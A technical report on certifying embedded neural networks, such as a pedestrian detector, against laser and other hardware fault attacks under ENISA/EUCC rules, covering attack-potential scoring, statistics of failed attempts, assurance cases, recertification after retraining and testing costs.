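| Samples needed | Under 10: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | None: 0/0; standard: 1/2; specialised: 3/4; bespoke: 5/6; several bespoke kinds: 7/8 |
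| Open samples | Public or not needed: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 5; critical: 9 (identification only) |

Open samples are chips on which the evaluators can run their own test programs or switch off some protections. They save time, but a real attacker may be unable to get them. The evaluators therefore rate the attack both with and without open samples, and normally use the lower total.

The cheapest successful attack decides the result:

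| Total points | The product withstands attackers with | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | No rating | None |
| 16 to 20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21 to 24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25 to 30 | Moderate attack potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High attack potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

A product can therefore pass even if the laboratory has broken it. A pass at level 3 means that the evaluators found no attack below 21 points, and they may well have found one at 25. The provider can challenge the scores, and if the provider and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides.

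### The 2023 laser attack, scored

The laser attack by Dumont and colleagues shows how this works for a neural network. The following scores are illustrative and unofficial. They assume a product with the same microcontroller and digit classifier, and a security target that requires at least 50% accuracy. Five bit-sets cut accuracy from 92% to 39%, so the attack counts as a success.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
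|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Public: 0 | Not applicable |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

The elapsed times are estimates. The identification phase requires an expert to adapt a published search to this chip's memory. A second attacker has the script and only needs to know how to operate the equipment. ENISA classes a high-end laser bench as specialised, along with most equipment that costs between 10,000 and 200,000 euros. The signal that Dumont and colleagues added to the code would normally make their device an open sample, but anybody can buy this microcontroller and load their own program onto it, so using one adds no points to the rating.

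The total is 20, which is enough for AVA_VAN.2. The product could get a "substantial" certificate although five faults ruin its accuracy.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the work took over a month, the total would be 22, which is enough for level 3 and so for a "high" certificate. If a voltage glitch could cause equally harmful faults, the equipment would be standard and the total would fall to 16. An evaluator should therefore publish the reasons for each score along with the total.

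### Where the tables fit badly

The example treats the weights as public, so it gives no points for knowledge of them. If the provider shares the weights only under a non-disclosure agreement, they count as restricted and the total rises to 22. The total is 24 if they count as sensitive and 26 if they count as critical. A total of 26 is enough for level 4, even though the chip and the network are the same.

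A provider has to justify these extra points. ENISA requires an audit of the sites where the developer keeps sensitive or critical information, so a company that keeps its weights on an ordinary shared server couldn't claim either class. The weights are also stored in every unit sold, and if a customer can read them out through a debugging port, the evaluator should treat them as public.

An attacker may also be able to steal the weights with the same laser. Dumont and colleagues simulated this on a larger digit classifier and recovered 91.9% of the weights' top bits by comparing the network's outputs with and without faults. If a similar theft gave an attacker enough information to plan the attack, the evaluator should replace the points for secrecy with points for the extra time. Even if the theft pushed the total time over a month, the attack would score 22 instead of 26.

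Stealing the model could score lower still if the security target promises to keep it secret. ENISA gives no exploitation points when the first attack reveals a master key that all units share, since a second attacker has nothing left to do. The weights are also the same in every unit, so by the same reasoning the theft would score only the 11 identification points, or 14 if it took over four months, and the product would fail at every level. A certification body might reject the comparison because the stolen copy has only most of the top bits, but the provider should find out whether it would before promising secrecy.

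The table has no row for training data. To turn stolen top bits into a working copy, Hector and colleagues assumed that the attacker had about 8% of the original data. Pictures of handwritten digits are free, but scans from a particular hospital could be harder to obtain than the laser. An evaluator could count the data as knowledge of the product or add the time needed to collect a substitute, and two laboratories might well choose differently.

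Partial success is harder to rate. If an experiment reveals part of a cryptographic key, ENISA asks the evaluator to work out how an attacker would get the rest. An attack that cuts a network's accuracy to 39% has no natural end point comparable to the full key. If the required accuracy had been 30% instead of 50%, the five bit-sets would not have been enough, and the attacker would have needed up to ten.

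Yet the attack with ten bit-sets would also score 20, since it takes the same bench, the same expert and hardly any more time. The fault budget, which largely determines the result of a simulation, may not affect the score.

The smartcard tables also assume that an attacker gains something by breaking a card on their own bench. A transient laser fault makes the pedestrian detector give wrong answers only while it is on the bench, so it endangers no one on the road. The samples row counts the units the attacker uses up but doesn't rate whether they can reach the victim's unit. The general Common Criteria methodology includes a "window of opportunity" factor, which ENISA's document replaces with the number of samples. For a car or an infusion pump, the evaluator needs to consider both.

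### Does any scheme cover neural networks yet?

Formally, ENISA's tables apply only to smartcards and similar devices, one of EUCC's two "technical domains". The other domain covers devices in a tamper-resistant case, such as payment terminals and the units that record lorry drivers' hours. Outside these domains, a product can normally reach AVA_VAN level 4 or 5 only under a protection profile (a standard set of security requirements for one type of product) that the scheme has adopted for this purpose. The list of such profiles in the December 2025 amendment is empty. A separate list of recommended profiles covers passports, SIM cards, payment terminals and similar products, but no neural networks.

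The maker of the pedestrian detector could still apply for level 3 or below with its own security target, which would list the weights as something to protect. For level 4, it would need an exception from the national authority, which would also have to approve the test method.

Evaluators have already applied the Common Criteria to AI software. sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.2* records a certificate for a framework that developers use to train and run networks. The evaluation excluded applications that use trained models, so it can't show how any particular network responds to a fault. TrustCB (2024), a certification body, reported on a later version of the framework in April 2024.

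An attack-potential table for neural networks is being developed. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes a planned standard for image recognition, including autonomous driving. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC WD 25959*, lists it as a working draft in February 2026. One of the standard's editors spoke at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome in October. The abstract, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), lists misleading inputs, data poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) as threats but doesn't mention hardware faults. If the table omits them, evaluators will have to rate misleading inputs on one scale and laser attacks on another, with no way to compare the totals.

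Another talk in Rome, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), proposed a protection profile for machine-learning systems in general. Under this proposal, evaluators would apply ordinary penetration testing to the assets listed in prEN 18282, the draft AI cybersecurity standard. The testing could cover hardware faults if those assets include weights in the device's memory. The conference programme (ICCC, 2026) also lists a proposal from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the test laboratory Serma for evaluating products with AI.

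Lighter schemes are available for connected devices. SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, from the industry association GlobalPlatform, lets a manufacturer reuse existing certificates for the chip and basic software. It has already been applied to cars, as the Rome programme includes Samsung's experience of certifying a digital car key at SESIP level 3. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) catalogues attacks for a related scheme, PSA Certified. That scheme's *Smart Camera SESIP Profile* (2022) covers a type of product that often contains a neural network, so it would be a reasonable model for a profile that also covers the network's weights. With a SESIP certificate for the platform alone, as with a chip certificate, the evaluator would still have to determine what a fault does to the particular network.

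### What a thousand failed attempts show

A score requires a successful attack, but often a laboratory has none to report. Suppose it fires 1,000 pulses at a device and none causes the intended fault. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 - p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The true rate may be zero, but it could also be as high as 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts succeeds with a probability of

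1 - 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95

The two 95% figures match because the upper limit is defined as the success rate at which 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. A laboratory that makes no more attempts than the attacker therefore can't rule out a high probability that the attacker will succeed.

To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the laboratory would need to make about 58,000 attempts without a success. If each attempt takes ten seconds, including a restart, that is almost a week of continuous testing, compared with about three hours for 1,000 attempts. This is feasible for one position and one setting, but not for every combination.

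Even the 0.3% applies only to attempts like those the laboratory made. Gaine and colleagues could make a chip skip instructions only by targeting about one eight-hundredth of its surface. Suppose a laboratory spreads 1,000 pulses evenly over such a chip, and a pulse on the sensitive spot works 13% of the time, as in one of the tests by Hommes and colleagues. The laboratory would see no successes in about 85% of such test runs. Its statistics would be right, since the average success rate over the whole chip is 0.016%. But an attacker who found the spot would need only about eight pulses.

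The laboratory should explain why the attempts failed. If the chip detected all 1,000 pulses and reset itself each time, a protection is probably working. If the chip did not react, a test on an unprotected chip of the same type can show whether the pulses had any effect.

Limiting the attacker's attempts can help more than extra testing. Some smartcards disable themselves when they detect attacks. If a device did so after ten failed attempts, an attacker with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would have a 3% chance per device and would use up about 34 devices on average. Under ENISA's table, needing that many samples adds as many as six points, which could raise the laser attack's rating from 20 to 26. But this protection suits a bank card better than a pump that has to keep running.

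ENISA's guidance on negative results is that an evaluator should spend no more than about three months attacking a product and should estimate how long the full attack would take. The estimate must come from measurements, not luck or intuition. For software attacks, GlobalPlatform's working group uses the smartcard ratings and plans a method for cases in which a laboratory can't demonstrate that a weakness is exploitable (*Attack Experts WG for CSVF*, 2026). Fault attacks on neural networks need such a method too, since a simulation may find bits that would ruin the network if changed, even though nobody has yet managed to change them on the chip.

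### From the hazard to the test result

By this stage, the evaluator has simulations, bench measurements, scores and failed attempts. A certification body needs to see how together they support the claim about the car. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a written argument that breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the pedestrian detector, it could look like this:

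| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion covers every way the network can cause harm | Hazard analysis of the braking system | A hazard nobody considered, such as a crash of the controller |
| An attacker can cause only lasting bit-sets, and at most three | Fault measurements on several chips | Faults that also reset bits, chips unlike the samples, or a cheap fourth fault |
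| The search found the worst sets of three | Several search methods, checked on problems with known answers | A stronger search, or numbers it left out, such as the biases |
| The device behaves as simulated | The same faults and pictures on both | Unexplained differences, or an accelerator that the laboratory didn't test |
| With these faults, the car still brakes when it should and only then | 300 approaches and ten hours of traffic | Recordings that don't resemble real traffic |
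| The cars on sale match the one tested | Hash of the program and weights, chip revision, settings | An update or a substituted part |

The last column is the most useful to a reviewer because each entry is something to check. For example, the laboratory might have run the network on the controller's main processor, while the production version uses a built-in accelerator to save time. The weights in Flash are identical, so their hash matches, but the accelerator first copies them into its own SRAM, where a laser can reset bits as well as set them. The fault model and the search that relied on it would then be wrong for the production version.

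The limit of three faults is the weakest point in this argument. Someone who has opened a controller and set three bits can probably set a fourth the same afternoon, and the attack's score would stay the same. The provider needs a physical reason for the limit, such as measurements showing that each lasting fault is likely to destroy the chip. Without such a reason, the provider would do better to add a cryptographic check of the stored weights at every start, which detects any number of lasting faults. The provider would then claim that an attacker can't get past the check, which a laboratory can test directly.

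Every assurance case leaves some doubts, and the certification body has to decide which it can accept. It might tolerate an unexplained difference between simulation and device on one picture in a thousand, but it shouldn't tolerate an untested accelerator, because nobody knows how large the error might be.

### When to reopen the certificate

An EUCC certificate normally lasts five years at most, and the products sold under it must be strictly identical to the one certified. Neural networks change far more often than smartcards do. The 2025 amendment to EUCC distinguishes minor changes, which don't weaken the certificate's assurance, from major ones, which may. For a minor change, the certification body adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. A major change requires a new evaluation. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one, and even a bug fix can count as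 major if its effects are hard to predict.

Retraining should count as a major change unless the provider shows otherwise, because the new network may be just as accurate but much easier to damage with faults. The provider does an impact analysis to identify which evidence depends on what has changed, and the laboratory repeats only that evidence.

| Change | What may no longer hold | The least to repeat |
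|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The list of the worst faults, and a monitor's normal range | The whole search in simulation, then a few faults on the device |
| Requantising | The effect of each bit, and which weights share a memory word | The search in the new format, and the comparison with the device |
| New compiler or inference library | The effect of skipped instructions, and where the weights are stored | Tests on the code, and the search if the laser now reaches different weights |
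| New chip revision | The fault model and the success rates | Measurements on the new chip, and the search if the fault model has changed |
| New search method | The claim that the search found the worst faults | The new search on the stored model |
| New or cheaper way to cause faults | The fault model and the attack's score | A new score, and bench tests if new kinds of fault are possible |

The last two can happen without any change to the product. EUCC allows a certificate to be reassessed when the threats change, and the certification body can then confirm, extend or withdraw it, or issue one with a different scope. Scores tend to fall over time, because attacks that once needed an expert become available as ready-made tools. If a proficient attacker, rather than an expert, could develop the laser attack in under a week, its total would drop from 20 to 16, one point above the score at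 which the product would fail at every level.

A full retest is safer than an impact analysis, because the analysis can miss dependencies the provider doesn't know about. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that a compiler setting can more than triple the number of dangerous code bits, which few engineers would guess. But if every update required a full retest, providers might delay improvements or security fixes to avoid the cost. A sensible compromise would be to do both for the first update. If the full retest finds nothing that the impact analysis missed, the certification body has some reason to accept an analysis alone for similar updates later.

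### How much testing a device deserves

ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN level 5 to take about three person-months, after the analysis of possible weaknesses. For a product built on an already certified chip, it expects one to three person-months. No comparable figure exists for embedded networks, but the work would be similar, with the fault search in addition.

At an assumed rate of 1,500 euros a day and 20 working days a month, three person-months cost 90,000 euros. That is 90 cents per car for a carmaker that sells 100,000 cars, but 450 euros per device for a company that sells 200 specialised medical devices. The company may also need to repeat part of the work after every update. If a provider retrained its network every month and each retraining required one person-month of testing, it would need one full-time evaluator.

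Laboratory time may be scarcer than money. A laboratory needs special authorisation to evaluate products for "high" certificates, and for smartcards it must also show it can carry out the relevant attacks. To test a neural network, it would also need someone who can run and judge a fault search. Certification already delays ordinary products, according to the organisers of a workshop at the Rome conference.

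EUCC requires the level of testing to match the risk of the intended use, which leaves room for judgement. For example, a neural network might control a waterworks pump from a controller in a locked cabinet. Anyone who can get a laser to that controller can also cut its cables, so the operator would learn very little about the real risk from a month of laser testing. The operator would probably do more good by spending the money on the lock, the alarm and a manual override.

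A simulation is still worthwhile for that pump. It needs no special equipment and takes hours or days for a small network. The result also helps with accidental faults, which a locked door doesn't stop. If a single wrong bit can make the pump run dry, the operator will want to know, because a worn-out memory cell could cause that error without an attacker.

A claim of low exposure also needs checking. A locked cabinet doesn't stop Rowhammer if the controller has DRAM and accepts programs from outside, and it doesn't keep an attacker from studying an identical controller bought second-hand. A hard-to-reach device may also become easy to reach if its owner later connects it to the internet for remote maintenance.

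For devices between these extremes, a fixed amount of testing may be the best trade-off. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security already runs a fixed-time certification scheme for IT products. With ten days to test an embedded network, a laboratory could spend the first three on simulation and the rest on the cheapest attack that could realistically reach the device, which will more often be a voltage glitch or malicious software than a laser. The certificate should then state the number of days, so that buyers don't mistake a ten-day test for a three-month one.
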